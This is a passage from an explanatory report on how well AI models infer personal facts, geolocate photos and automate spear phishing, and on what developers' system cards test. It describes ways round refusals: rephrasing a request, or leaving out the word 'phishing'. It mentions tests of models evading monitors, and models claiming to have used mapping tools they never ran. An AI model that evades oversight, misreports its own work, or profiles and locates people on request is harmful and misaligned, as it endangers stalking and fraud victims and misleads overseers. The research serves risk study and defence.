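| People found if the 980 refused users ask again innocently | 100 | 900 |

A card that reported only the refusal rates would make the two models look equally safe. But even when every stalker admits his purpose, model B finds nine times as many people as model A. In the last row, each refused user deletes the sentence about his ex and sends the photograph again with the holidaymaker's question. Model B then finds 882 more people, 900 in total, and its refusal rate on the test is still 98%.

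Stricter refusals could fix the last row only by denying the holidaymakers a harmless service. OpenAI's safety tests with images would miss the problem because they use requests that the company's rules disallow, so they would include a bare question about a location only if the rules prohibited it.

Context can help reveal what a user intends. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is clear only from the whole exchange. It also tests a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. This safeguard would be well suited to detecting stalking, since a man might ask about a woman's gym on Monday and her car on Thursday. It cannot catch a man who asks one question about one photograph, because there is nothing to combine.

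### Public bodies and benchmark counts

Governments also test models, but the results developers report come mostly from listed domains. Before it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic shared the model with outside groups, some of them government organisations. Anthropic names the four risks specified in the EU Code as subjects of this testing, but introduces them with "including", so the groups may have tested other things too. For Claude Opus 5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, contributed cyberattack and alignment tests.

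The institute's interests are wider than those contributions suggest. In February 2025 the British government announced that the institute would have a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, and named fraud among the crimes AI could enable. Such a team has good reasons to share some findings only with police or developers, so system cards are a poor guide to how much work it has done.

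Counting the questions in public benchmarks, the shared tests that anybody can run, can also reveal gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted 194,955 of these questions by the capabilities and risks in the EU's framework. It found none about evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or carrying out AI research, and concluded that public benchmarks alone cannot show that a developer has assessed risks as the Code requires.

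A count of this kind can miss privacy and fraud testing, because sorting questions into the risks on a list shows only how well the benchmarks cover that list. A count by the EU Code's four specified risks, for example, would be the same whether the benchmarks included ten questions about scams or ten thousand.

*Bench-2-CoP* found no questions about evading oversight in the benchmarks it examined, but Anthropic and OpenAI both reported several tests of it in their 2026 cards, including whether a model can do forbidden work without a monitoring system noticing. A hazard can therefore be missing from a large collection of public benchmarks while developers test it themselves, or begin to soon afterwards. The same could be true of fraud. But unlike fraud, oversight evasion was already on the lists, which gave developers a reason to build the tests and publish the scores.

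Publishing a capability score would not settle much by itself. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on biology, cyberattack and AI research. He complained that the companies usually did not explain why their results showed that a model was safe, or what result would have changed their minds. The scores also depended heavily on method. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to give the model several attempts. His examples involve 2025 models, and OpenAI's newer card partly fixes the problem by including biology thresholds. But if the best-funded domains had these problems, a first score for fraud would probably have them too.

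### How far the claim holds

Anthropic's work on military targeting measured how well models can locate people, which is the clearest exception to the claim that developers test these skills only by checking whether models refuse. The same skill would help a stalker, but the test was not designed out of concern about stalking.

For fraud and covert tracking, the scores in these cards measure how willing the model is to help. Neither the Opus 5 card nor the GPT-6 Sol results include a test of how well the model could run a scam or compile a file on a private person if it tried. The cards include neither a capability test nor a refusal score for inferring someone's income, health or religion from ordinary posts.

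Developers do score some of the underlying abilities, but as selling points. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports results on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, which test how well a model finds obscure information online. A model that improves at this has probably also improved at researching private individuals. It is hard to say by how much, because information about a person is scattered across old accounts and local news pages, and benchmark answers may not be scattered in the same way.

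Developers already know how to test both a model's skill at a harmful task and its willingness to do it. Anthropic tested a version of Opus 5 without safeguards on political influence campaigns and found it well below the level needed to run an operation on its own. It then confirmed that the finished model still refused such tasks. The same pair of tests would work for romance scams, with actors or consenting volunteers as the targets.

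Some developers may already have run such tests privately. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards and withholds details that could help attackers. Developers have reason to keep a working jailbreak or a persuasive script secret, but much less reason to withhold a percentage score, since publishing it would let the public see how capable the model is without teaching swindlers anything.

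## How well can models infer personal facts from ordinary text?

Academic researchers have done most of the capability testing on attribute inference, which developers' system cards leave out. The researchers usually have a model guess personal attributes and score it by the share of guesses that are right.

More formally, let *u* be a person, *t* the text that *u* wrote, and *a* an attribute such as home town or income. The model reads *t* and returns a guess for each attribute. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the score for one attribute as:

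accuracy(*a*) = (people whose value of *a* the model guessed correctly) ÷ (people evaluated)

Top-1 accuracy counts only the model's first guess, while top-3 accuracy counts a success if any of its first three guesses is right. If someone lives in Qatar and the model guesses Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain, in that order, it fails on top-1 and succeeds on top-3.

Here is an invented post to try it on:

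> Subway was off again so I was half an hour late to the school. Turns out the wean wants to drop maths for her Highers.

"Wean" means child in the west of Scotland and in Northern Ireland. Highers are Scottish school exams, which rules out Northern Ireland. New York and Toronto also have subways, but Glasgow is the only Scottish city with one. No single clue identifies the city, but together the three leave little doubt. The writer also has a child of about 15 or 16, so is probably between 35 and 60. The post doesn't show whether the writer is a man or a woman, but a model that has to answer will pick one.

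Suppose the writer is a 47-year-old woman living in Glasgow and the model answers "Glasgow, 45, male". Researchers often count an age within five years as correct, so the model gets two out of three right. If she worked in Glasgow but lived in Paisley, a town just outside the city, only the age would be correct.

Attribute inference is a different privacy problem from the recall of memorised data. A model trained on a leaked phone list might repeat a number from it, but it can't recall data about people who weren't in its training set. It can still infer facts about those people from a post they wrote this morning, so keeping a person's data out of the training set doesn't protect them from this.

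### The Reddit study of 2023

Researchers were profiling authors from their writing long before chatbots existed. Entrants in PAN, a yearly text forensics competition, trained specialised programs, usually to guess a writer's sex or age. Now anyone can ask a general-purpose language model about any attribute without training anything. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) describe *Beyond Memorization* as the first comprehensive study of language models' ability to infer personal attributes from text.

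The ETH Zurich team collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles, written between 2012 and early 2016. They read the profiles themselves and recorded whatever they could work out about eight attributes, rating how certain they were of each answer. Unlike the nine models they tested, they could see which forum a comment came from and use search engines for the hard cases.

GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% top-1 accuracy and 95.2% top-3. Size seemed to matter, since the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest 66%. GPT-4's first guesses varied a lot by attribute:

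| Attribute | Labels tested | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Current location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

To check for memorisation, Staab and colleagues gave models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and asked them to continue each one word for word. The models reproduced only material that appears widely on the internet, such as well-known jokes and web addresses. The team couldn't run this check on Anthropic's models.

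GPT-4's speed and low cost may matter more than its accuracy. Two people spent a combined 112 hours over a week labelling the profiles, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4, running eight requests at once, took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or about four cents per person profiled. It was roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper.

The models rarely refused. Meta's models answered every request, while Anthropic's declined 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, so a filter meant for a purpose other than protecting privacy may have caused them.

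### What the 85% leaves out

GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy is much higher than its chance of guessing a fact about a random Reddit user, because Staab and colleagues chose forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves and could only score facts that a human reader had found. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible facts, and the test covered 1,066 of them, about a quarter. GPT-4 got roughly 911 right, fewer than two per person, and nobody knows how it would have done on the untested facts.

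How much this matters depends on who is using the model. A stalker is after one particular person, who may never have posted anything revealing, while a swindler can run the model over a whole forum and write only to the people whose posts reveal personal facts.

The labels are also guesses, because nobody asked the Reddit users to confirm them. If the labellers and GPT-4 both took a joke about being broke literally, GPT-4's wrong answer was marked correct. A second labeller checked about a quarter of the labels, and the two agreed on 222 of the 246 that both felt sure about, though they could have made the same mistake on some of those. GPT-4 scored 92.7% on the 222, so some of its apparent errors may have been bad labels.

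Base rates, meaning how common each answer is, can also inflate the score. On a forum where 70% of the writers are men, a program that always answers "male" scores 70% without reading the text. Sex made up about a quarter of the labels, and GPT-4 got nearly all of them right. Without those labels, its overall score falls to about 81%. I would put most weight on its 86% score for current location, because it had to name a place with no list to choose from.

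### Newer tests, with better and worse labels

In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models that could browse the web only the Twitter usernames of 1,384 survey participants. They compared the models' inferences about age, sex, social class and politics with the participants' own survey answers, and reported "reasonable accuracy". The OpenAI models and the web-browsing version of Llama never refused to look someone up.

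Base rates can inflate the accuracy of age guesses. One of the four age categories was "25 to 64", and the original survey sample had a median age of 33, so a program that always chose that category would probably be right for most people.

*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) handles this problem better by comparing its models with two programs that used only census figures. The models inferred facts about people from the ads those people had seen online. One program always gave the most common answer, and the other picked answers at random in census proportions. Google's Gemini beat both on nearly every attribute, so it was using information from the ads.

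Many researchers now use invented people, which avoids exposing real ones. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) covers more than 500 synthetic profiles with text and images, and reports that six models were more accurate and faster than human participants. Two other models graded the answers, which is a weakness. Synthetic text could also make the task too easy if the generated posts contain obvious clues. But GPT-4 scored lower on the synthetic comments that Staab and colleagues released (73.7%) than on their real profiles, perhaps because it had only a single comment to work from.

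Models also make up personal details when they have very little information. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), 12 models wrote personalised material from a few known facts about a user, and between 35% and 49% of each model's claims about the user went beyond the evidence. Someone who asks a model to profile a stranger will therefore get a mix of sound deductions and inventions, and may not be able to tell them apart. These errors matter little to a swindler, who loses only one reply when a detail is wrong, but a stalker given the wrong street may go to someone else's home.

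### Finding a home from a week of tweets

In its September 2026 test of home location, Anthropic based the reference answers on the tweets' location tags rather than a reader's guesses. It used GeoText, a public collection of tweets from 2010, and hid the tags from the models. It defined a user's home as the centre of the small cluster of points from which they sent the most tweets. That is usually reasonable, though it would fail for a student who tweeted mainly from the library.

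After Anthropic removed users with no clear home, 1,697 remained. Each model received a restricted search tool and one week of a user's posts, with codes in place of names. A monitor blocked any search that contained a user's code or text copied from a post.

| Model | Median error |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 20.1 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 20.9 km |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.7 km |
| Kimi K3 | 26.4 km |
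| GLM 5.2 | 31.0 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.3 km |
| Always guessing New York City | 727 km |

The last row is the base rate, which shows how far off a program would be if it always guessed New York. Anthropic checked this because many of the users lived there, and the models did much better than the program would.

GeoText has been public for 16 years, so the models might have memorised it. To check, Anthropic gave them only the codes of 185 other users, without their posts, and asked where each one lived. No model could place them, and the median errors ranged from 800 to 2,000 km, compared with 677 km for always guessing New York.

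An error of 20 km usually means the right metropolitan area, which is useful to a swindler who wants to mention the local hospital but not to someone looking for a front door. At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 users, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. Anthropic looked at how:

- 95 of them had mentioned something explicit, such as a dormitory, a named venue, a street or a zip code.
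- 17 gave themselves away only through their language and the subjects they wrote about.
- 23 were mostly lucky guesses, where the model named the middle of a metropolitan area and the user happened to live nearby.

Finding someone's home from dialect and bus routes, the feat that sounds most alarming, worked for 17 of 1,697 people (1%). In most of the other cases, a patient human with the same week of tweets could have spotted the clue. But few people would read a week of tweets from each of 1,697 strangers, and Anthropic argues that the labour required, more than secrecy, has protected most people until now.

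The sample may exaggerate the danger, because people who let Twitter publish their coordinates in 2010 were perhaps less guarded than most people today. But Anthropic thinks its own restrictions may have held the models back, and that open web search and several rounds of research would improve their accuracy. The models often tried to identify users by name to find them. In one case, a memorial post included a grandmother's surname, and two models searched genealogy records for it. They found the family's metropolitan area, but their guesses were about 90 km from the user's home.

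Kimi K3, which anyone can download, came within about 6 km of the best model. Anthropic's refusals and account bans would not stop someone who runs it on their own computer.

### Leaks through an assistant's messages

AI assistants that write on a user's behalf can also reveal private facts from what they remember about that user. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *InferPriv* with five current models. Each assistant had a memory file about an invented user, including three records that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy, religion or debt. It then answered a routine message for the user, for example from someone booking hotel rooms. A second model read only the reply and was allowed up to three guesses about the user's private life.

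Huang and colleagues scored only tasks that the assistant could complete without the sensitive records. They also ran each task with those records removed and subtracted any correct guesses, since the second model might sometimes output "diabetes" by luck.

When instructed not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the sensitive fact, but a second model still inferred it in 25.2% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the fact in 0.9% of cases and revealed it indirectly in 16.2%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did worst, naming it in 14.7% and revealing it indirectly in 37.4%. Without the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol named the fact in 10.3% of cases and revealed it indirectly in 40.8%.

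These rates overstate the risk from any single message, because the assistant wrote five replies for each task and one revealing reply was enough to count as a leak. Some of the clues classed as indirect are also obvious, such as carrying insulin (without the word "diabetes") or requesting a halal meal. Others are subtler, such as asking for less salt (high blood pressure) or a room away from the lifts (insomnia).

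The recipients in this test were honest people who happened to notice personal details. A swindler could pose as a conference organiser and ask about meals and rooms to draw out such details. In 2023, Staab and colleagues simulated a similar approach with a friendly chatbot that steered the conversation to find out users' age, sex and home location. It got 59.2% of these right, though GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users.

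### Can people tell what they are giving away?

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 Americans to read short synthetic posts and judge which of eight attributes a model could infer. Only one could be inferred from each post, and participants recognised it 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They were fairly good at noticing when a post revealed a location, but only 21% noticed when one revealed an occupation.

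The participants then tried to rewrite the posts to hide the attribute, and succeeded 28% of the time. ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time with the same information. One participant succeeded by changing "MBA" to "my degree". Another changed "driving them around" to "gave them rides", which failed to hide that the writer was a taxi driver.

Most people paraphrased, which worked least often because it usually keeps the clue. In the rewrites that Wang and colleagues examined closely, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, replacing a detail with something more general worked 67% of the time, and making the text vaguer worked 71% of the time. These percentages are useful only for comparing methods, because the researchers deliberately picked about as many successful rewrites as failures.

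### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is software that blanks out names, places, dates and numbers. Staab and colleagues ran a Microsoft tool that does this on their Reddit comments, and GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. The tool worked best where people had stated a fact outright. On the facts that human readers found hardest to infer, overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, because the tool left in slang and habits of speech.

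Rewriting can go further. In the Glasgow post, "wean" could become "daughter", "Highers" could become "exams" and "subway" could become "train". These changes would remove the clues to the city and keep the complaint, but the post would still show that the writer has a teenager, and "maths" would still suggest that the writer isn't American.

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, compared several tools on Reddit-style posts. They measured how often a model could still infer the writer's attributes and how much of the meaning was left:

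| Method | Attributes still inferred | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 65% | 100% |
| Microsoft's masking tool | 41% | 79% |
| Ordinary paraphrasing | 61% | 94% |
| Rewriting against a model that plays the attacker | 37% | 83% |
| IntentAnony (their own method) | 35% | 96% |

IntentAnony first infers what the writer is trying to say, then removes personal clues that don't help to say it. On a second dataset, rewriting against an attacker gave better protection than IntentAnony, with 33% of attributes still inferred compared with 41%, but kept less of the meaning. Masking made text much harder to read.

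Each tool hid some personal facts better than others. IntentAnony cut the rate of correct guesses about location from 59% to 10% but left the rate for income at about 74%. Income is grouped into a few broad bands, so an attacker can guess it fairly well from the general tone of a post or from base rates alone.

Another approach is to try to make the attacker's model refuse. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, add a string of characters to the end of a post, leaving the original text unchanged. They find the string by trial and error, swapping pieces in and out until the model tends to begin its answer with words such as "I cannot". On four small models that anyone can download, this reduced the accuracy of the model's inferences from around 50% to below 7%.

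The method needs access to the model's internal probabilities, so Yan and colleagues couldn't use it against GPT-4o or Gemini. Against those models they could only rewrite the posts, which cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to about 27%. An attacker who noticed a strange string at the end of a post could also delete it.

All of these defences have to be in place before somebody copies the post. The people whose tweets are in GeoText posted them in 2010, and they can't change the copies that researchers or others already have.

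## How well can models tell where a photograph was taken?

Photographs can also reveal where people are, even with the GPS data removed. Phones save GPS coordinates in the picture file as metadata (data stored alongside the image), and privacy guides have long told people to delete it before posting. A vision-language model, which works with images as well as text, can still estimate the location from the scene itself.

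### How a model reads a scene

Models use much the same clues as a well-travelled person: signs, buildings, cars, trees and road markings. Their accuracy depends on what the picture shows. For Popular Science's *What to remove from photos before posting online*, a reporter gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude a photo of the Strand in London, and all three recognised it from the buildings and vehicles. When given a photo of a nearly empty road in Russia that showed little besides trees and road markings, all three could name only the country.

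Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* explains that reverse image search tools such as TinEye turn a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and look for matches in a database, so they depend on the database already holding a similar picture. Most of the models that the Review tested instead described the picture in words, turned the description into search queries and refined them until they reached an answer. This method can work on a picture that nobody has published before.

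A clear clue can mislead a model that doesn't weigh it against the rest of the picture. Anthropic showed three of its models a photo of a Stags Head pub in Cape Town. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both focused on a better-known Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5's reasoning became confused and ended with Melbourne, Australia. Claude Mythos 5 combined the clues in the picture with general knowledge and answered Cape Town.

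Each clue changes how likely each location is. Suppose the pub's name makes New Zealand four times as likely as Cape Town (the numbers here are invented). The picture also shows part of a car's number plate, of a kind 20 times as common in Cape Town as in New Zealand. The odds are now five to one in favour of Cape Town. A model that can't make out the plate, or doesn't know what South African plates look like, will still choose New Zealand. Anthropic thinks the Mythos models' large lead over Opus 5 comes from better vision and more knowledge of the world.

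Models with web access can also search for clues. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), a test by fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), included a photo of the Chilean coast. ChatGPT identified a pier, searched the web, and found a 2023 government decree that mentions a pier and promenade at Bahía Porvenir. Gemini started from a lens-shaped cloud, which forms where strong, moist wind crosses mountains. The fact-checkers think searching is faster when a picture shows something man-made, but they warn that after a wrong first guess, a search can easily keep turning up support for the mistake.

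### Anthropic's 6,000 photographs

In its September 2026 test, Anthropic used photographs from a public Flickr collection and hid their precise location tags from the models. It spread the sample across the continents and removed pictures that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. The models had no search engine or other tools. The table gives each model's median error, so half of its guesses were closer than that and half were further away.

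| Model | Median error | Guesses within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Anthropic published both the median error and the share of photographs placed within a kilometre, and the gaps between models differ greatly depending on which measure is used. Mythos Preview's median error is about a fifth of Opus 5's, but it placed only about a third more photographs within a kilometre. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median error, yet Kimi K3 got within a kilometre about 1.7 times as often.

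The Flickr collection is public, like the GeoText tweets, so the models might have memorised it. To check, Anthropic ran a second test on images from after the models' knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends. It gives no figures but reports a similar distribution of results, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the scores.

### "Superhuman" compared with whom?

Anthropic concluded that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". It had no human scores for the Flickr photographs, so it compared the models with players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Google Street View scene and mark its location on a map. The human scores came from 458 competitive matches that Haas and colleagues at Stanford analysed in 2024. The median error was 151 km in the Champion Division (the top 0.01% of players), 174 km in the Master Division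 and 1,714 km in the Gold Division. Mythos Preview's median error on the Flickr photographs was about a quarter of the Champion Division's on Street View.

Anthropic acknowledges that the tasks differ, and that the human players had an advantage because they could look around and move through the scene, while the models saw a single frame. But the choice of pictures may favour the models, because Flickr users photograph things that interest them, whereas the game can put a player beside any stretch of road. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. The models did poorly on generic street-level images but reached 61% accuracy on others.

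Holiday photos can be even easier to locate. Clubic's *90% du temps, une photo de vacances suffit à trahir votre position* reports that the security software company McAfee gave 21,236 travel photos, mostly from public image collections, to two free models that run on a user's own computer. The models named the correct city and country 87% and 91% of the time. Mythos Preview, a far more capable model, was off by more than 37 km on half of Anthropic's photos. The choice of photos can evidently affect a score more than the choice of model, so testing humans on one set and models on another can't show whether humans or models are better.

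Researchers at Georgia Tech made the fairer comparison by giving experts and models the same images (Georgia Tech, 2026). Three highly skilled human geolocators, who received 500 images each, reached 96% accuracy, while the best model tested reached 90%. The models tested included GPT-5 and versions of Gemini. Newer models have since come out, and one of them might well have closed the gap.

Alan Ritter, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, told the university that when OpenAI released GPT-4 Vision, the company said the model could do little more than recognise a city or a famous monument. His team was sceptical of developers' statements about this skill, and found that such models were among the best available at locating images, even without special training.

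Anthropic has good evidence that its best models can beat strong GeoGuessr players at naming the right region from a single outdoor photo. Calling the models "superhuman" overstates this evidence, because GeoGuessr players have a time limit and can't look anything up, while a professional investigator can spend days on one picture with maps, satellite images and a search engine.

### Bellingcat's unpublished photographs

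Bellingcat, a group of investigators who work from public sources, routinely locates photographs and videos. For Bellingcat, Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, tested Anthropic's claim with 52 photographs that had never appeared on the internet, so no model could have memorised them. Such tests are rare, according to Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*. Each model had to give one set of coordinates per photograph.

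Postma and Ramalho scored the answers in two ways. The first was GeoGuessr's own scoring system, which Haas and colleagues had worked out from the game. *PRIV-LOC*, an online game in which visitors compete against AI models, gives the formula, where *d* is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the true spot:

score = 5000 × e^(−*d*/1492.7)

| Distance from the true spot | Score |
|---|---|
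| 500 m | 4,998 |
| 5 km | 4,983 |
| 200 km | 4,373 |
| 2,000 km | 1,309 |

This formula distinguishes a guess in the right country from one on the wrong continent, but it gives almost no extra credit for finding the right street. A guess 5 km away scores only 15 points less than one 500 m away. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a Mean Log Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards each tenfold improvement equally, so cutting an error from 5 km to 500 m counts as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km.

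Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photographs (about 19%) within a kilometre of where they were taken, and the top performers placed more than half within 25 km. With so few photographs, 10 successes are compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 32%, a range that includes Anthropic's 23.7%.

The results from Bellingcat and Anthropic agree more than their conclusions do. A model that places more than half the photographs within 25 km has a median error below 25 km, which is lower than Mythos Preview's 37 km, though on different pictures. Postma and Ramalho accept that models have improved markedly and can, under some conditions, narrow down a location faster than a person. They object that no model came close to finding the exact spot every time. Anthropic had presented the skill as part of military targeting,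 where a wrong location can kill the wrong people.

Few of the models declined any of the photographs. The commercial service GeoSeer declined four of the 52 as unsuitable for geolocation, and a Mistral model declined one because it contained too little information; neither cited privacy as a reason.

The fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻 ran a smaller version of the exercise in November, with 10 photographs from colleagues' phones. The free version of ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km and placed six of the 10 within a kilometre. ChatGPT could search the web and Anthropic's models could not, so Anthropic's figures may understate the accuracy an ordinary user can get. But the fact-checkers ran each tool only once and warn that 10 photographs are too few for firm conclusions.

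In their test, the ranking of the models also depended on the scoring. GeoSeer and the Chinese chatbot Doubao earned more total GeoGuessr points than ChatGPT because they performed more evenly across different kinds of picture, but ChatGPT placed more photographs within a kilometre of where they were taken. A newspaper that checks pictures from around the world might reasonably prefer GeoSeer, while someone trying to find a particular house would do better with ChatGPT.

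### How quickly the skill improved

Bellingcat's earlier tests show how recent this skill is. In June 2025, shortly after ChatGPT users began sharing impressive examples of it locating photos, Bellingcat gave 25 travel photos to 20 models and compared their answers with those from Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. Only a few ChatGPT models did better than Google Lens, and not by much, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025).

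In August 2025, Bellingcat found that the newly released GPT-5 was worse at locating photos than the older OpenAI model that had won in June. Given a photo of the beach at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, the most expensive versions of GPT-5 placed it in France, according to a reprint of Bellingcat's article by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Google's AI Mode, the new winner, was the only model to name the right town. A developer that assumed a newer model was at least as good at everything would have overestimated GPT-5's ability to locate photos.

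For the October 2026 test, Postma and Ramalho used harder photographs and accepted only one answer for each, so subtracting one year's score from another's doesn't measure how much models improved. But the best models did much better even though the test was harder, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

### What a kilometre means to someone in the picture

An error of 37 km leaves about 4,300 square kilometres to search. Narrowing the whole world to that area from one unlabelled photograph is remarkable, but like the 20 km errors with tweets, it doesn't lead anyone to a house. An error of 1 km leaves about three square kilometres. In a city, that area might still contain thousands of homes, but a stalker could search its Street View images for one that matched the photograph. The share of guesses within a kilometre is therefore a better measure of the danger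 to a victim than the median error.

Even so, the 23.7% figure does not measure the chance that a model will find a particular person's home. Anthropic's photographs show all kinds of outdoor scenes, some much easier to recognise than an ordinary residential street. Anthropic also removed the pictures that nobody could place. Many of the photographs people post would fall into that group, because a picture such as a selfie against a bedroom wall may contain almost no clues to its location.

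But people rarely post only one picture. If a model had an independent 23.7% chance of guessing within a kilometre for each of five photographs taken near someone's home, the chance of at least one such guess would be about 74%. The real chance would probably be lower, because photographs of the same street tend to be similarly easy or hard to place, and the stalker would also have to work out which guess was right. Still, if three of the five guesses fell in the same neighbourhood, he would know to start looking there.

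The need to check answers is also the best argument for keeping humans involved. *GeoRC*, the Georgia Tech project's paper, found that the best models predicted locations about as well as experts but were worse at giving reasons that others could check. Fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻 noticed that models' explanations also sometimes cited mapping tools that the models had not used. A later reply from ChatGPT acknowledged that the model had never run the three-dimensional terrain matching in Google Earth. An investigator who relied on such an explanation to publish a location could accuse the wrong army of a massacre.

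Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat made a similar point in April 2025, in a comment that Willison (2025) reprinted. He compared the models to an electric whisk, which does the same job as a hand whisk but faster, and said the cook still has to check the result.

### The harms, and the case against a ban

*Nowhere to Hide?* (2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, describes a broad range of harms. The immediate ones include covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and doxxing, which means publishing someone's private details to expose them to harassment. The report also lists threats that particularly affect women. Other harms are less direct. People may avoid a demonstration if they think any photo of it could reveal where they were, and social media companies could infer locations from users' pictures and make money from that information, even if those users had removed the GPS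 data.

That report came from a research project involving three universities and funded by the UK AI Security Institute. So at least one government body has paid for capability testing on a hazard missing from all four lists.

People can only partly reduce their own exposure. Popular Science suggests restricting who can see a picture, which takes less work than blurring shop names and backgrounds. Restricting access doesn't help if a friend posts the same picture publicly.

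A ban on the skill would be hard to justify because it has many good uses. Grainge and colleagues mention disaster response, navigation and geography teaching. A rescue team could use a picture of a flooded street to find the people who sent it. Privacy International, despite its concerns, says the skill may help investigative journalists and robot developers. Bellingcat and 澎湃新闻 both use geolocation to check whether a picture shows what somebody claims.

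Restricting a specialised tool is easier. Graylark Technologies, a Boston company, first offered its photo-location service GeoSpy to the public. People used it to check rental advertisements, among other things, but some began offering tracking services to private detectives. Clubic reports that Graylark then closed free registration and limited access to police and government agencies. That stopped the public from using GeoSpy to follow people, but tenants could no longer use it to check that a flat was real.

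A general-purpose model locates a street using the same knowledge that lets it translate a sign or identify a tree, so it has no separate location feature to restrict. If it refused to locate a photo, a user could ask about the sign and the tree and work out the location from the answers. A developer could instead train the model to name the city but not the street when a picture appears to show a private home. This would be a sensible compromise for most users, though fact-checkers would lose some of the precision they need. It would not affect the downloadable Kimi K3, which placed about one in six of Anthropic's photographs within a kilometre.

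## Can models research a person and write a convincing fraud message?

A spear phishing message has to turn facts about a person, such as their home town, employer or hobby, into a believable story. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether AI models can do the whole job, from looking a person up to sending the email. The models have done well enough that human labour no longer has to limit how many people a scammer targets. It is much less clear how much money people lose as a result.

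### What the work consists of

A targeted fraud has roughly five stages. The fraudster collects public facts about the target, known as open-source intelligence (OSINT), and works out which online accounts belong to that person. They then choose a pretext, a story that gives the target a reason to respond, and write the message. Finally, they check who responded and adjust the next batch of messages.

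Researching the target used to take the most time. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) prepared emails to four people by hand. On average, they spent 23 minutes collecting facts about each person and 10 minutes writing. A chatbot that only wrote the email would have saved them less than a third of that time.

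The researchers' own software automated the whole sequence. GPT-4o searched the web for information about the target, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compiled a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used the profile to write an email. The software also recorded who clicked, so that later emails could build on what had worked.

The models never refused to research anyone. Most refused to write an email when the request included the word "phishing" but agreed when it didn't. Heiding and colleagues point out that only the sender's intentions separate a good phishing email from a legitimate one.

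### An experiment with 101 recipients

Heiding and colleagues recruited people through campus flyers and university mailing lists, and offered a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers didn't mention phishing or say that they would track clicks, because a warning would have made people suspicious. A university ethics board had reviewed the plan, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

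The researchers then divided the participants at random into four groups. The control group received a spam email that the researchers had toned down because mail programs blocked the original. Human experts wrote the second group's email, which offered places on a research project. Claude wrote a separate email for each person in the other two groups, and in one of those groups a human could correct Claude's research or text before sending.

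| Type of email | People who clicked | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The counts are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages and add up to 101. The intervals are calculated from these counts using Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples, and show which true click rates are reasonably compatible with each result.

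The experiment gives good evidence that the AI emails drew more clicks than the spam. Even on a cautious reading, the gap in click rates is at least 17 percentage points, and the toned-down email was probably harder to spot than ordinary spam.

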